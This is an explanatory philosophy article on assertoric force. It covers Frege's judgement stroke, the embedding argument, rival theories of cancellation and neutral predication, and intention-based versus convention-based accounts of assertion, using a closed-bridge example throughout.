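# Assertoric force and judgement: whether representations make claims by themselves, and whether judging requires a public practice of giving reasons

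## What is assertoric force, and how does it differ from content?

A sentence or thought has assertoric force when somebody puts its content forward as true, or takes it to be true, rather than merely considering it, asking about it or wishing for it. The term goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), who wrote of the *behauptende Kraft*, or asserting force, of an utterance. Few philosophers deny that a sentence can represent a bridge as closed without anyone claiming that it is. They disagree about what turns representing into claiming. Some hold that a representation has force unless something removes it. Others trace force to a speaker's aims, to public conventions or to the role that a state plays in a mind. Philosophers also disagree about whether a creature could judge anything outside a community whose members challenge and defend one another's claims. These disputes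 began with statements and arguments, and they now extend to pictures, visual experience, animal minds and AI-generated text.

### One sentence, four uses

A road worker radios her depot, "The bridge is closed." A driver who has heard a rumour asks, "The bridge is closed?" A planner in an emergency drill says, "Suppose the bridge is closed; then the ambulances need the northern road." An actor playing a road worker says, "The bridge is closed," on stage.

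All four use a *representation*, which is anything that presents things as being a certain way. Sentences, thoughts, photographs and a map with a red cross over the river are all representations, and on many views so are perceptual experiences. The *content* of a representation is what it presents as being so. Here, the content is that the bridge is closed. It is the same in all four uses, but only the road worker claims that it is true. If the bridge turns out to be open, she has made a mistake and her depot can complain, while the driver, the planner and the actor have made no such mistake.

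The road worker is making an *assertion*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. The entry groups assertion with asking, wishing and commanding, all of which J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, called illocutionary acts. Assertoric force is one illocutionary force among several. The American logician C. S. Peirce had similarly distinguished a proposition from what someone does with it. He wrote that a proposition that someone affirms, doubts, asks about or wishes for "does not thereby become a different proposition".

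Assertion is public, while *judgement* is the mental act of taking a content to be true. The road worker presumably judged that the bridge was closed when she saw the barrier, before she reached for the radio. *Belief* is the lasting state that a judgement may begin or express. At dinner she still believes that the bridge is closed, even though she is thinking about something else. *Idle thought*, or entertaining a content, is having it in mind without taking it to be true or false, as when someone daydreams about closed bridges.

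Philosophers also distinguish these states from desires by their *direction of fit*. The entry "Bridge closed, 14:00" could appear in a log of closures or in a work order for the road crew. If the bridge is still open at two o'clock, the log is wrong and the clerk should correct it, but the order is not wrong and the crew should close the bridge. A belief, like the log, is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is like the order in that the world is supposed to change to match it. But direction of fit does not pick out assertoric force, because a guess that the bridge is closed also has to match the world, yet falls short of a flat assertion. The planner's supposition is an even stranger case, since its content is false if the bridge is open, but she has made no error.

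Defining assertion as "presenting something as true" does not explain much, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In one sense, an obsolete label on a bottle still presents the bottle as containing what it used to contain, and a rusty "Bridge closed" sign in a ditch still presents the bridge as closed, though nobody is now claiming either thing. Guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true in some way. A sense of "present" strict enough to exclude all these cases seems to be just the sense of "assert", which would make the definition circular. The definitions above therefore identify the phenomenon but leave open what it consists in.

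### Grasping, judging, asserting

In Frege's account, a person first grasps a thought, then may judge it true, and may then assert it. By a "thought" he meant what a declarative sentence expresses, something true or false that many people can grasp, not an episode in one person's head. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, a selection that includes an unpublished draft of 1897, he defined judging as inwardly recognising that a thought is true, and asserting as communicating that recognition. He added, "We can think without making a judgement."

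Frege's best argument for separating grasping from judging comes from questions. It appears in his late essay "Negation", available in English in Geach and Black (1952), *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege*. A driver who asks whether the bridge is closed must already understand what he is asking. If understanding a thought meant seeing that it was true, he would have his answer before he asked. And if only true thoughts existed, a question whose correct answer is "no" would have no content, so a jury that acquitted could not have agreed beforehand on what it was deciding. Grasping a thought and judging it are therefore different acts. Frege then extended this result to statements. The reply "The bridge is closed" expresses the same thought as the question, so the statement too must combine a thought with something more.

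Frege defines judging as recognising a truth, which makes error hard to explain. Nobody can recognise that the bridge is closed if it is open, yet people misjudge such things every day. *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth* (2021) proposes that Frege was describing judgement from the point of view of the person judging. For her, to judge is to acknowledge a truth, but it does not follow that she is right. This reading keeps Frege's definition and allows for error, which any usable account of judgement must do.

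### What the judgement stroke marks

Frege's *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script"), published in 1879, introduced a symbolic language for proofs with a notation for this distinction. A horizontal line before a sentence, "— A", which Frege later called "the horizontal", gathers what follows into a single content. Adding a short vertical line at its left end, the *judgement stroke*, turns the whole into a judgement, "⊢ A". A writer who puts down "— the bridge is closed" only presents the idea for readers to draw consequences from and test, while one who puts down "⊢ the bridge is closed" expresses a judgement that it is so. Frege noted that the idea "house" cannot follow the stroke, but the circumstance that there are houses can.

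At first Frege explained the whole sign "⊢" as a predicate common to all judgements, equivalent to "is a fact". Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, counted this as a slip that Frege later corrected. A speaker can put "that the bridge is closed is a fact" after "if" without asserting it. Adding "it is true that" doesn't produce an assertion either, since an actor who adds those words to his line still asserts nothing. Later writers used the actor's case as evidence about convention. By the time of his lecture "Function and Concept" (1891), Frege held that the stroke stands for nothing. On this view, "5 > 4" written by itself makes no assertion, but "⊢ 5 > 4" does. He argued that nobody could express a mere supposition without some such separation of the act from its subject matter.

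Frege also used the stroke in proofs. As Kissine (2008) points out in *Assertoric Commitments*, Frege reserved the word "inference" for deriving truths from truths, so it made sense to mark every step from axiom to theorem as a judgement. Kissine takes this to rule out proof by contradiction, which starts from a false assumption. In "Negation", Frege avoids this problem by never asserting the false assumption or inferring anything from it. He lets it occur only as part of a longer true thought, such as the conditional "if P, then Q", which he then turns into "if not Q, then not P".

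### The embedding argument

The best-known argument for distinguishing force from content uses conditionals. Frege provided the basis for it when he observed that a juror can accept that if the accused was in Rome when the victim died, then somebody else is the murderer, without knowing where the accused was or whether he is guilty. Frege counted one act of judgement here and three thoughts: the whole conditional and its two parts. The British logician Peter Geach developed this into a general argument and named it "the Frege point". Applied to the bridge example, the argument is as follows.

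1. Someone who asserts "If the bridge is closed, the ferry runs" does not thereby assert that the bridge is closed. She may have no idea whether it is.
2. From that conditional, together with "The bridge is closed", it follows that the ferry runs. Logicians call this form of inference *modus ponens*.
3. The inference is valid only if "the bridge is closed" has the same content inside the conditional as it has standing alone. Otherwise the argument trades on an ambiguity, like "If the bridge is loose, see a dentist; the bridge is loose; so see a dentist", said of a structure over a river.
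4. Someone who uses "The bridge is closed" by itself as a premise does assert it.
5. So one and the same content occurs with assertoric force in one place and without it in the other, and the force is not part of that content.

*Embedding* means placing a sentence or thought inside a larger one, where nobody asserts it. "If" is one way to do this, and "or" is another. Someone who says "Either the bridge is closed or the sign is out of date" asserts neither half. But the truth of the whole depends on the truth of its halves, so Geach concluded that the halves must be true or false whether or not anyone asserts them.

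Geach was responding in part to Gilbert Ryle, who had found the idea of an unasserted statement paradoxical. Ryle held that the clauses of a conditional only specify possible statements, and are no more statements than a licence to export bicycles is a bicycle. Geach thought the puzzle came from the word "statement". If we instead say "proposition", meaning a form of words that puts something forward for consideration, the same proposition can be asserted in one place and unasserted in another. He also used the argument against philosophers who said that to call an act bad is to condemn it and not to describe it. A father may reason that if doing a thing is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad; that tormenting the cat is bad; and that getting your little brother to torment the cat is therefore bad. He condemns nothing in the conditional, but "bad" must mean the same throughout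 or his argument is invalid.

Negation is also part of content rather than force. "The bridge is not closed" can follow "if" just as "the bridge is closed" can, and someone who says "If the bridge is not closed, the ferry stays in dock" has not denied that the bridge is closed. Frege and Geach therefore treated rejecting a thought as asserting its negation, not as a separate force opposed to assertion. Predication is distinct from assertion too. Speaks (2009), in *The Normativity of Content and ‘the Frege Point’*, restates Geach's point that a speaker can predicate an expression of a thing without asserting that it is true of that thing.

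Geach held that almost no part of an ordinary sentence carries assertoric force. The only clue is negative: in a work of non-fiction, readers presume that a sentence standing alone between full stops is an assertion, if its grammar allows. He admitted a few exceptions. Someone who asks "Is the ferryman aware of the fact that the bridge is closed?" asserts that the bridge is closed while asking a question, and putting "if" in front of such a sentence does not cancel the assertion. Geach analysed these cases as two acts in one sentence and set them aside.

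### Two questions that come apart

The question of where assertoric force comes from is separate from the question of whether judging requires a *practice of giving and asking for reasons*, a social practice in which people make, challenge and defend claims and draw consequences from them. Every pairing of answers to the two questions is at least coherent. The questions are easy to confuse because assertion is a public act and judgement can look like assertion performed in private.

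Geach, borrowing from Spinoza, described a boy whose mind is wholly occupied with the thought of a winged horse and who knows nothing that would rule such a creature out. The boy cannot help assenting. On this theory a thought has force by default and loses it only as an element in a more complicated thought. Nobody has asked the boy for reasons, and nothing in the story needs anyone to. (Geach floated the idea and declined to insist on it; the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France (2021) presents it as an alternative to the picture of forceless propositions to which force is added from outside.)

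Suppose a castaway who has lived alone since infancy wonders whether the rope bridge across the gorge still holds. At first she has no view. Then she walks down, finds it cut, and judges that it doesn't hold. If she can do this, force is added to a thought she already had, and no public practice adds it. Frege's definition of judging as an inward recognition fits her case well enough.

When a harbour clerk tells a captain "The bridge is closed", the captain may ask how she knows and may repeat the claim to others on her authority. If she says the same words to test a microphone, she commits herself to nothing. On the American philosopher Robert Brandom's theory, as Kissine reports it, to assert something is to take on a public commitment of this kind. Even a belief, on this theory, counts as a belief only because it can serve as a premise and a conclusion and is open to criticism. Force is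 then something added to the words, and judging does depend on a public practice of giving reasons.

The remaining pairing, that representations make claims by themselves and that judging requires a public practice of giving reasons, needs a more contrived example. In an imagined village, children first learn "the bridge is closed" only as a claim that others may dispute. Until someone teaches them "if" and "suppose", they can't say or think it without claiming it. Their first contents have force built in, and embedding them under words like "if" later removes it. But a child who grew up outside the village's arguments would have no such contents, and so would judge nothing.

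## Could force be part of the content itself?

Most philosophers after Geach took the embedding argument to show that contents carry no force. Since 2007, Peter Hanks has argued that they must. On his view, if a thinker takes no position on whether the bridge is closed, their thought can be neither true nor false, and so cannot be the thought that the bridge is closed. He then has to explain why someone who says "If the bridge is closed, the ferry runs" has not claimed that the bridge is closed.

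### Hanks's argument from truth and falsity

Hanks begins with an old puzzle about what holds a content together. Schmitz and Mras, in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on this debate, quote a classic statement of it by Bertrand Russell. He found in 1903 that he could analyse "A differs from B" into A, difference and B, but that listing these three did not give him the proposition back. Likewise, a list containing the bridge and the property of being closed is neither true nor false. The content that the bridge is closed is true or false, so it must have something the list lacks.

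Frege thought of contents as abstract objects that represent things as being a certain way whether or not anyone thinks them. Hanks and another philosopher of language, Scott Soames, reply that this takes representation for granted when it needs explaining. They start with what people do. Someone picks out the bridge, thinks of the property of being closed, and *predicates* it of the bridge, that is, ascribes the property to it. She thereby represents the bridge as closed. If someone else does the same, their two particular acts are *tokens* of one *type* of act, much as two couples can dance the same waltz. Hanks and Soames identify the content with the type.

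They disagree about what predicating involves. Hanks holds that whoever predicates being closed of the bridge thereby takes a stand on whether it is closed. Reiland (2019), in *Predication and the Frege-Geach Problem*, reconstructs his argument, which comes to this when applied to the bridge:

1. To predicate being closed of the bridge is to do something that is true if the bridge is closed and false if it is open.
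2. To do something falsely is to do something incorrect.
3. Suppose that predicating were neutral, so that a person could do it without taking a stand on whether the bridge is closed.
4. Then she would have done nothing incorrect if the bridge turned out to be open.
5. So her act would not have been false, which contradicts step 1. Predicating must therefore involve taking a stand.

Hanks supports step 4 by comparing predicating with sorting marbles. Putting a blue marble on the red pile is a mistake if someone is sorting the marbles by colour, but not if she is only clearing the table and takes no position on which marble belongs where.

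"Taking a stand" means something fairly weak here. Reiland (2019), in *Predication and Two Concepts of Judgment*, distinguishes it from the kind of judging that interests theorists of knowledge, in which a person settles a question on the basis of her evidence. A driver who guesses that the bridge is closed has taken a stand in the weak sense but has not settled the question.

Step 2 is the weakest. In *Global Expressivism and the Puzzle of Truth-Apt Sentences*, Barker agrees that an assertion has to be true to be correct, but he denies that this makes truth a kind of correctness. The planner in the emergency drill seems to support him, since what she supposes can be false without her making an error. Without step 2, the argument shows only that people who take no stand make no mistakes, which Frege could accept. Hanks can answer that "suppose" puts the planner's predication in a special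 context, but that answer depends heavily on how he treats special contexts.

### Cancelling the force

The word "if" creates one such context. On Hanks's account, someone who says "If the bridge is closed, the ferry runs" predicates being closed of the bridge, so it looks as though she must be committed to its being closed. She plainly isn't. Hanks, in *On cancellation*, discusses the same difficulty with "or", and answers that such contexts *cancel* the force of the predication. So do "not" and the stage of a theatre. "And" does not, since someone who says "The bridge is closed and the ferry runs" has asserted both things. Adapting Frege's sign, we can write the free-standing judgement as

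⊢ ⟨the bridge, being closed⟩

and the same predication under "if" as

~⊢ ⟨the bridge, being closed⟩

where the tilde stands for cancellation and not for negation.

Reiland objects that Hanks faces a dilemma. If cancellation destroys the predication, the "if" clause becomes only a list, with nothing in it to be true or false. If cancellation removes only the commitment, whatever binds the bridge and being closed together remains, so the binding never needed the commitment, as Soames held.

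Hanks replies that cancellation removes nothing from a predication, and that a cancelled predication is "more than predication, not less". Reiland explains this reply using the British philosopher Michael Dummett's account of acting. Dummett held, against Frege, that an actor does more than assert, not less, because he acts out making an assertion. Perhaps the speaker of a conditional likewise makes the full predication, but in a setting where it doesn't count.

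Cancellation works better for the theatre than for logic. Everyone can see that an actor's lines don't count as assertions because he is on a stage, at an advertised time, speaking as someone else. Hanks has no comparable explanation for "or". "Not" is harder still, because if a cancelled judgement is a complete judgement with something added, then a person who judges that the bridge is not closed also judges that it is closed, and so contradicts herself. Reiland finds it incredible that people overlook this contradiction, and that seems right.

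Hanks once wrote that nothing an actor does during a play can turn her utterances into assertions. François Récanati called this indefensible. An actor who sees real flames and screams "Fire!" can sometimes make the audience understand that she means it. García-Carpintero argues that Hanks and Récanati both rely on faulty conceptions of fiction.

In the abstract of a Collège de France talk, *varieties of cancellation*, Hanks now argues that each kind of cancelling context has its own local explanation and that it is a mistake to want a general theory. He adds that Frege needs cancellation too. Frege held that the form of a declarative sentence contains assertion, and the clause after "if" has that form, so something about the conditional must cancel the assertion. Unlike Hanks, however, Frege could remove the force from the sentence and still have the thought, because on his view force never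 held the thought together. Manolakaki warns in *Force Cancellation and Force Liberation* that cancelling contexts could multiply without control. Comparisons seem to be another kind, since someone who says "It is more likely that the bridge is closed than that the ferry is full" has asserted neither clause.

### Does modus ponens survive?

Geach's modus ponens is also the best test of cancellation. Its premises are "If the bridge is closed, the ferry runs" and "The bridge is closed". On Hanks's account, the speaker predicates being closed of the bridge in both premises, but commits herself to its being closed only in the second. Schmitz, in *Force, content and the varieties of unity*, asks whether the tilde, Hanks's symbol for cancellation, marks a difference in meaning. If it does, the second premise no longer matches the "if" clause and the inference is invalid. If it doesn't, the tilde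 is redundant, because the word "if" already shows that the speaker is uncommitted.

Hanks had anticipated the objection. He accepts that the tilde marks no difference in meaning. On his view, the two occurrences are tokens of exactly the same type of act, and only their surroundings differ. That seems to be enough for the inference to be valid. Validity depends on whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false, and this depends on the contents of the clauses. If contents are types of act, and both occurrences are tokens of one type, then the clause has the same content in both premises. Similarly, a chess player who tries out a rook move while analysing a game with a friend makes the same move she might make in a tournament, although it can lose her the match only in the tournament.

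However, the reply undermines the argument that led Hanks to built-in force. As Geach argued, the clause after "if" has to be true or false, yet its speaker takes no stand on the bridge. Steps 3 to 5 were supposed to rule out a predication that is true or false without committing the speaker. Hanks could say that the clause gets its truth conditions from its type, and that the type gets them from occasions on which people do commit themselves. His remark that a child could not predicate hypothetically before predicating in earnest fits this answer. But he would then be giving up the idea that each act of predication needs its own commitment to be true or false. As Schmitz observes, Soames can also reply that neutral predication is basic in a different sense, because every committed predication includes it.

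### Dividing force in two

Récanati, in *Force cancellation*, tries to escape Reiland's dilemma by using the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between two kinds of force. The *tropic* marks the kind of speech act a clause is suited to, which distinguishes "the driver takes the northern road" from "take the northern road". The *neustic* marks the speaker's endorsement. In "If the bridge is closed, take the northern road", the first clause has the tropic of an assertion and the second has the tropic of a command. Neither has a neustic, since the speaker has not asserted that the bridge is closed or unconditionally told anyone to take the northern road.

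Récanati's account of ordinary speech has a similar structure. A speaker uses conventional means to indicate an act, such as an assertion, which she usually but not always performs. A driver who has just crossed the river and says mockingly, "Oh yes, the bridge is closed," indicates the clerk's assertion without making one himself. In cancelling contexts, Récanati says, responsibility shifts to somebody else or to the same speaker at another time. When an "if" or a stage performance removes the neustic, the tropic remains and unifies the content.

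This preserves the unity of the "if" clause, but it concedes the main point to Soames. Hanks argued that only taking a stand could make a combination of the bridge and being closed true or false. Adding the tropic does not amount to taking a stand, since it only marks the clause as suitable for claiming and unsuitable for commanding. If that is enough to bind the content, endorsement was not needed. Schmitz raises two further difficulties. If the neustic is part of a sentence's logical form, as Récanati seems to hold, then the premise and the "if" clause in modus ponens do not match. And if a speaker only *indicates* an assertion, it is unclear what turns the indicating into asserting when she speaks in earnest.

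### Commitment in an act and commitment to it

Schmitz keeps force in the clause without appealing to cancellation. He distinguishes the commitment *in* an act from the speaker's commitment *to* it. An assertion that the bridge is closed has a commitment in it wherever it occurs. Someone who puts "if" in front of it, or turns it into a question, performs a further act that lets her display the assertion while suspending her own commitment to it. On this view, Geach was right that the speaker is uncommitted, but wrong to infer that what she puts forward has no force.

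His best evidence comes from commands, which most discussions of the embedding argument leave out. "Close the bridge?", asked by a crew member who is unsure of her orders, is a different question from "Is the bridge closed?" Somebody who put forward only the bare combination of the bridge and being closed would leave her hearers wondering whether she wanted to discuss a fact or a plan. Commands also affect which inferences are valid. Adapting one of his examples:

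1. If the bridge is closed, take the northern road!
2. Close the bridge!
3. So take the northern road!

This is a bad inference. The "if" clause concerns whether the bridge *is* closed, and an order to close it does not establish that it is. We also cannot read the first line the way some philosophers have proposed, as a single order to make the whole conditional true, because a driver could then obey it by dragging the barriers aside and opening the bridge.

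These examples show that the clauses of a conditional differ in the way that claims differ from commands, but not that the "if" clause is an assertion. Either a tropic or separate kinds of content for statements and orders would explain that difference, and Hanks himself recognises three kinds of content, one each for claims, orders and questions. Schmitz compares an actor's lines with counterfeit money, which nobody can explain without mentioning money. But since counterfeit money isn't money, the comparison supports the view that we need the notion of assertion to explain what happens under "if", and leaves open whether anyone asserts anything there.

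Schmitz's account also has a problem with the sentence as a whole. He puts a force on each clause and none on the conditional, and suggests that we might stop calling such compounds true or false and speak only of accepting them. Frege's juror, who has no view about either half of his conditional, would then not be judging anything to be true, though he seems to have learned something about the case.

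### Barker's challenge to forceless sentences

Barker asks how a sentence that nobody is asserting comes to be *truth-apt*, meaning suitable for evaluation as true or false, and what gives "The bridge is closed", as a particular speaker uses it, the truth condition that the bridge is closed. He argues that a rule of English cannot simply stipulate this truth condition, because a sentence can be true only if it already means something. The speaker's intentions cannot supply it either, since nobody can intend a thing to be true unless it is already the kind of thing that could be. A convention of asserting the sentence only when one believes that the bridge is closed presupposes an interpretation of the sentence, and it does not settle what the sentence means when nobody is asserting it. If the sentence got its truth condition by picturing a state of affairs, it would be a name for that state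 of affairs. Finally, a causal link between uses of a sentence and the facts could not explain truth conditions in mathematics, where the facts do not vary, and speakers' errors disrupt the link elsewhere.

Orders add to the difficulty. On the classical view, "Crew, close the bridge!" contains the content that the crew will close the bridge. But nobody calls the order true when the crew obeys, so representing a state of affairs cannot be enough to make a sentence truth-apt. Some philosophers add that a truth-apt sentence must be able to go after "if". Barker replies with declarative sentences that work as orders. When a manager tells her crew, "You will close the bridge by two," her sentence has the grammar of a statement, but read as an order it cannot go after "if". He suspects that the only rule that sorts such cases correctly is that truth-apt sentences can go after "if", which is circular.

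These objections are brief, and a defender of neutral content could contest several of them. They also don't support Hanks's view. Barker thinks that if a sentence must carry a commitment to be truth-apt, it stops being truth-apt when the commitment is cancelled. He similarly objects to Schmitz that if only the displayed assertion is truth-apt, the clause that displays it is not.

His own solution is the *proto-assertion*. Speakers acquire the habit of saying "The bridge is closed" when their goal is to express a certain state of mind and back it up with reasons. A speaker uses the same habit when she says these words after "if", but there she lacks that goal and signals that she lacks it. A liar also lacks the goal, but signals that she has it. The shared habit explains why the content seems the same in all three cases. Because it is a habit for asserting, nobody could describe a proto-assertion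 without mentioning assertion.

The proposal treats the "if" clause neither as a cancelled claim nor as free-floating content. But the states of mind it relies on are theoretical posits. Barker says they are not beliefs and are not true or false in themselves, and he leaves much of how they work to empirical research. It is also unclear why being ready to give reasons should make an utterance true or false. Barker puts a similar question to Brandom, but it also applies to Barker's own theory.

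### Predicating neutrally, or grasping without predicating

Soames treats predication as neutral. On his account, someone who predicates being closed of the bridge *entertains* the thought that it is closed, and judging adds an endorsement. A person who judges that if the bridge is closed, the ferry runs has entertained both halves, combined them and endorsed only the whole, so the embedding problem doesn't arise. Negation isn't a problem either, because a person can entertain a thought and judge it untrue without contradicting herself. Soames can also explain modus ponens easily, because the same neutral predication occurs in both premises. He still has to answer Hanks's question of how a combination with no commitment in it can be true or false. There must be an answer, since conditionals contain such combinations, but that doesn't tell us what the answer is.

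Reiland thinks that Hanks is right about predication and that Soames is right about conditionals. In his view, to predicate is to take a stand, and a content is a type of stand-taking. But a person can think of a type of act without performing it, as when a cook thinks through how to make dough without making any. Reiland calls the corresponding relation to a content *grasping*. Like referring to a thing, grasping has an object and is not itself true or false. But it requires more than knowing a name. Someone who has picked up the word "Logicism" in conversation can refer to the view that mathematics reduces to logic without any idea of what it would be to hold that view. To grasp the content that the bridge is closed, a person must be able to judge that it is, and must think of that judgement in the way this ability makes possible.

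On the three accounts, then, a speaker does different things with the clause "the bridge is closed" under "if":

- Hanks: ~⊢ ⟨the bridge, being closed⟩, a predication whose force the context cancels.
- Soames: – ⟨the bridge, being closed⟩, a neutral predication.
- Reiland: GR(⊢ ⟨the bridge, being closed⟩), a grasp of a judgement that nobody is making.

Reiland's version handles modus ponens neatly, since the speaker grasps in the first premise the same type of judgement that she performs in the second. He also argues that both his rivals already need something like grasping. To judge that a thought is untrue, a person has to think about the thought itself. Soames accepts that this takes more than entertaining the thought, and says that some creatures can entertain a thought but not think about it.

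The difficulty for Reiland lies outside conditionals. Ghalbi, in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, objects that some acts represent without committing anyone, and that Reiland still needs cancellation to account for them. Daydreaming is a plausible example. Someone who daydreams that the bridge is closed seems to be representing the bridge, but on Reiland's account she would apparently have to be thinking about a kind of judgement.

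### Force as applying a content to the world

The philosopher of language Peter Pagin offers a way to keep contents neutral and still let force connect them with reality. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, he describes assertoric force as what applies a content to an index. An index is a circumstance in which a content can be true or false, and for an assertion it is typically the actual world. Some philosophers think the truth of a content can also vary with the time and the speaker, and for them the index includes those too. The content that the bridge is closed is true in some circumstances and false in others, and the road worker asserts it about the actual one.

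This suggests an answer to Hanks. The planner's content is true in the situation she invented for the drill, and it may be false in the actual world. It has these truth values whether or not she takes a stand on it. If she then radios the same words to the depot as a report, she applies the content to the actual world and can now be wrong about the bridge. So a neutral content can have truth conditions, even though making a mistake requires force.

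Pagin's account has two limits. It starts with contents that are already true or false at circumstances, so it doesn't explain how anything comes to be true or false, which Hanks and Soames both wanted to know. Application to the actual world also seems too broad to pick out assertion, because a driver who asks "The bridge is closed?" is asking about the actual bridge. Pagin has a second notion of force that might narrow the account. An utterance is assertoric for the speaker if she makes it partly because she believes its content, and for the hearer if he believes the content partly because he observes the utterance. Pagin leaves open how the two notions are related.

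### Committal types and uncommitted tokens

Hanks holds that the content that the bridge is closed is a type of act, and that to perform it in the basic way is to commit oneself. He does not hold that every token with this content, whether a sentence, thought or sign, involves somebody or something asserting it, since he says that a person can predicate in a cancelling context without asserting or judging. Schmitz comes closest to accepting this claim about tokens, because he finds the same assertion in every context. But he too says that the speaker of a conditional has not committed herself to its clauses, and that it would be false to report her as having asserted them.

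The embedding argument therefore refutes the claim about tokens but not the claim about types, since Reiland accepts all of Geach's examples and still builds contents out of judgements. Hanks has shown that Frege and Soames still have something to explain, but he has not proved that neutral predication is impossible. His argument treats falsity as a fault in what someone does, yet his own conditionals contain false predications in which nobody is at fault.

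The choice between these theories matters most for creatures that might think without judging. On Soames's account, nothing about entertaining thoughts prevents a creature from doing so all its life without endorsing any. On Reiland's account, a creature that lacks the ability to judge could not do this, because grasping the thought that the bridge is closed requires being able to judge that it is. But even if Reiland is right, the content of the rusty sign in the ditch does not determine whether anyone is now claiming that the bridge is closed.

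## Does force come from the producer's aims or from public conventions?

If content does not determine whether anyone is making a claim, something else must. Suppose a highways clerk draws a bridge with a barrier across it. She can send the drawing to the depot to report that the bridge is closed, or put it before the council as a proposal to close the bridge. She can also sell it to a publisher to illustrate a story about a village that a flood has cut off. If the bridge is open and full of traffic, only the report is a mistake. The *argument from varied use* draws a conclusion from such cases:

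1. The same drawing can be a report, a proposal or an illustration to a story.
2. Nothing in the drawing changes from one use to the next.
3. So whatever makes it a report lies outside the drawing.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. A trainer can use it to show a pupil how to stand or how not to stand, and a historian can use it to show how a certain man once stood. Wittgenstein compared the picture to a chemical radical, a group of atoms that passes unchanged from one compound to another. His example is more striking than the clerk's drawing because a trainer can use the same picture to recommend a stance or to warn against it.

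Maps are no different, even though people usually make them to tell others where things are. Someone can use a map with a red cross over the river to tell drivers in the depot that the bridge is closed, a planner can use an identical map to propose a closure, and a novelist can print it at the front of a thriller. Adding the legend "Closures in force today" does not turn the map into a report, because the novelist can print the legend too.

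The argument does not show what outside the drawing makes the difference, because both the clerk's purpose and the customs around her, such as those for closure forms, council papers and storybooks, vary between the three cases.

### Grice's three intentions

Suppose a road worker and a driver share no language. She sketches the bridge ahead with a barrier across it and holds up the sketch. He works out that she wants him to think the bridge is closed, and he turns round. They have no convention for using sketches, so her aim seems to have made this one a report.

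The British philosopher Paul Grice analysed what speakers mean in terms of such aims in his paper "Meaning" (1957). He did not define assertion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* adapts his analysis into a definition. A speaker S asserts that p by making an utterance if and only if there is a hearer H such that:

- (i) S intends the utterance to produce in H the belief that p;
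- (ii) S intends H to recognise that S has intention (i);
- (iii) S intends H to believe that p at least partly because S has intention (i).

The road worker meets all three conditions. A case from Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, shows why condition (i) is not enough. A man is rehearsing a line from *Guys and Dolls* about having gone to a prayer meeting. He knows that someone is eavesdropping from his closet who doesn't know he is rehearsing, and out of spite he hopes the eavesdropper will believe the line. He wants his words to produce a belief, but he asserts nothing. Condition (ii) rules him out because he wants to keep his aim hidden. Condition (iii) separates telling from showing. If the worker walks the driver to the river and lets him see the barrier, he believes the bridge is closed because of what he sees, and her wanting him to believe it plays no part in his belief.

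P. F. Strawson noticed that a devious speaker can satisfy all three conditions while intending the hearer to think that she doesn't satisfy them. He added a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the third, but a speaker can be devious about that one too. John Searle, and later Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, tried to stop the regress with a single intention that the hearer recognise that very intention. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that spelling out the content of such an intention would never end, so no human being could have it in mind.

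### Speakers who do not expect belief

A more basic difficulty is that speakers can assert something without having intention (i), as when they have no hope of persuading their hearers. Joan of Arc might tell her accusers that God tells her what to do, knowing that they are too prejudiced to believe her. A witness who is stonewalling repeats his story without expecting anyone to accept it. In one of Green's examples, the speaker has no hearer at all. He addresses unkind remarks to a portrait of his rich uncle, who left him nothing but the portrait.

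In another of Green's cases, a mathematics teacher finishes a proof and states the theorem. She wants her pupils to believe it because of the proof, and she would be disappointed if any of them believed it partly because she wanted them to. She has asserted the theorem without meeting condition (iii).

On Searle's version of the account, the speaker need only intend the hearer to understand her, so Joan of Arc and the witness can make assertions, but the account still doesn't cover the portrait. A defender of Grice might say that the nephew is only pretending to tell his uncle something. Green replies that this would be plausible if such speakers did not mean to be answerable for what they say. But someone lost in the woods may call for help without expecting anyone to hear, and still mean to be answerable for the call. Green does not claim these cases are decisive.

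Green's own proposal still appeals to the producer's aims but does not require an audience. An act is *overt* if the agent does it intentionally and also intends to make that intention manifest. In Green's example, one person jaywalks without noticing, another does it on purpose, and a third adds a swagger so that anyone watching could tell it was on purpose. Only the third jaywalks overtly, and he does so even if nobody is looking. If asserting is overtly expressing a belief, then Joan of Arc and the nephew are both asserting. Green thinks a definition in terms of overtly taking on a commitment would work equally well.

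This is the best version of the aims account, because it explains why the man rehearsing his line asserts nothing, and it does so without requiring Joan of Arc to hope for converts. It is less clear whether the road worker's sketch counts as an assertion on this account. Green points out that people cannot *tell* someone something, or *say* that it is so, without using language, and these words are near-synonyms of "assert", but he does not settle the question. The driver has the same complaint if the bridge turns out to be open, whether or not the sketch is an assertion.

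### Dummett's convention

A clerk who fills in an official closure form while thinking about lunch has still reported a closure. Cases like this suggest that force depends more on public practice than on anything in the producer's mind. Michael Dummett defended such a view, holding that to assert is to deliberately utter a sentence that hearers recognise "as being used according to a certain general convention" (quoted by Green).

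This convention must be separate from the conventions that give words their meanings. Everyone agrees that word meanings are conventional, since English speakers could have used another word for bridges. But a sleepwalker who mumbles "It's raining outside" uses words with their conventional meanings and asserts nothing. Green opposes *force-conventionalism*, the claim that a further layer of conventions turns meaningful words into assertions. He defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that is to some degree arbitrary and that people have reason to follow. Driving on the right is an example, since driving on the left would have worked as well.

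Some acts, such as marrying or declaring war, clearly need conventions of this further kind, because nobody can perform them without an established procedure. Strawson pointed out that other acts do not, since a person can accept offered food just by showing willingness to take it, even without a shared culture in which a convention could have developed. The road worker's sketch suggests that reporting is more like accepting food than like getting married.

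The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked Dummett's view in "Communication and Convention", published in Polish as Davidson (1997), *Komunikacja i konwencje*. On his reading, the proposed convention is that, outside special contexts, hearers understand anyone who utters a declarative sentence as intending to say something true. Dummett had argued that listing the conditions under which each sentence is true does not explain what truth is, just as describing the winning position in each game does not explain what winning is. The convention was supposed to supply the missing connection between truth and what speakers are trying to do.

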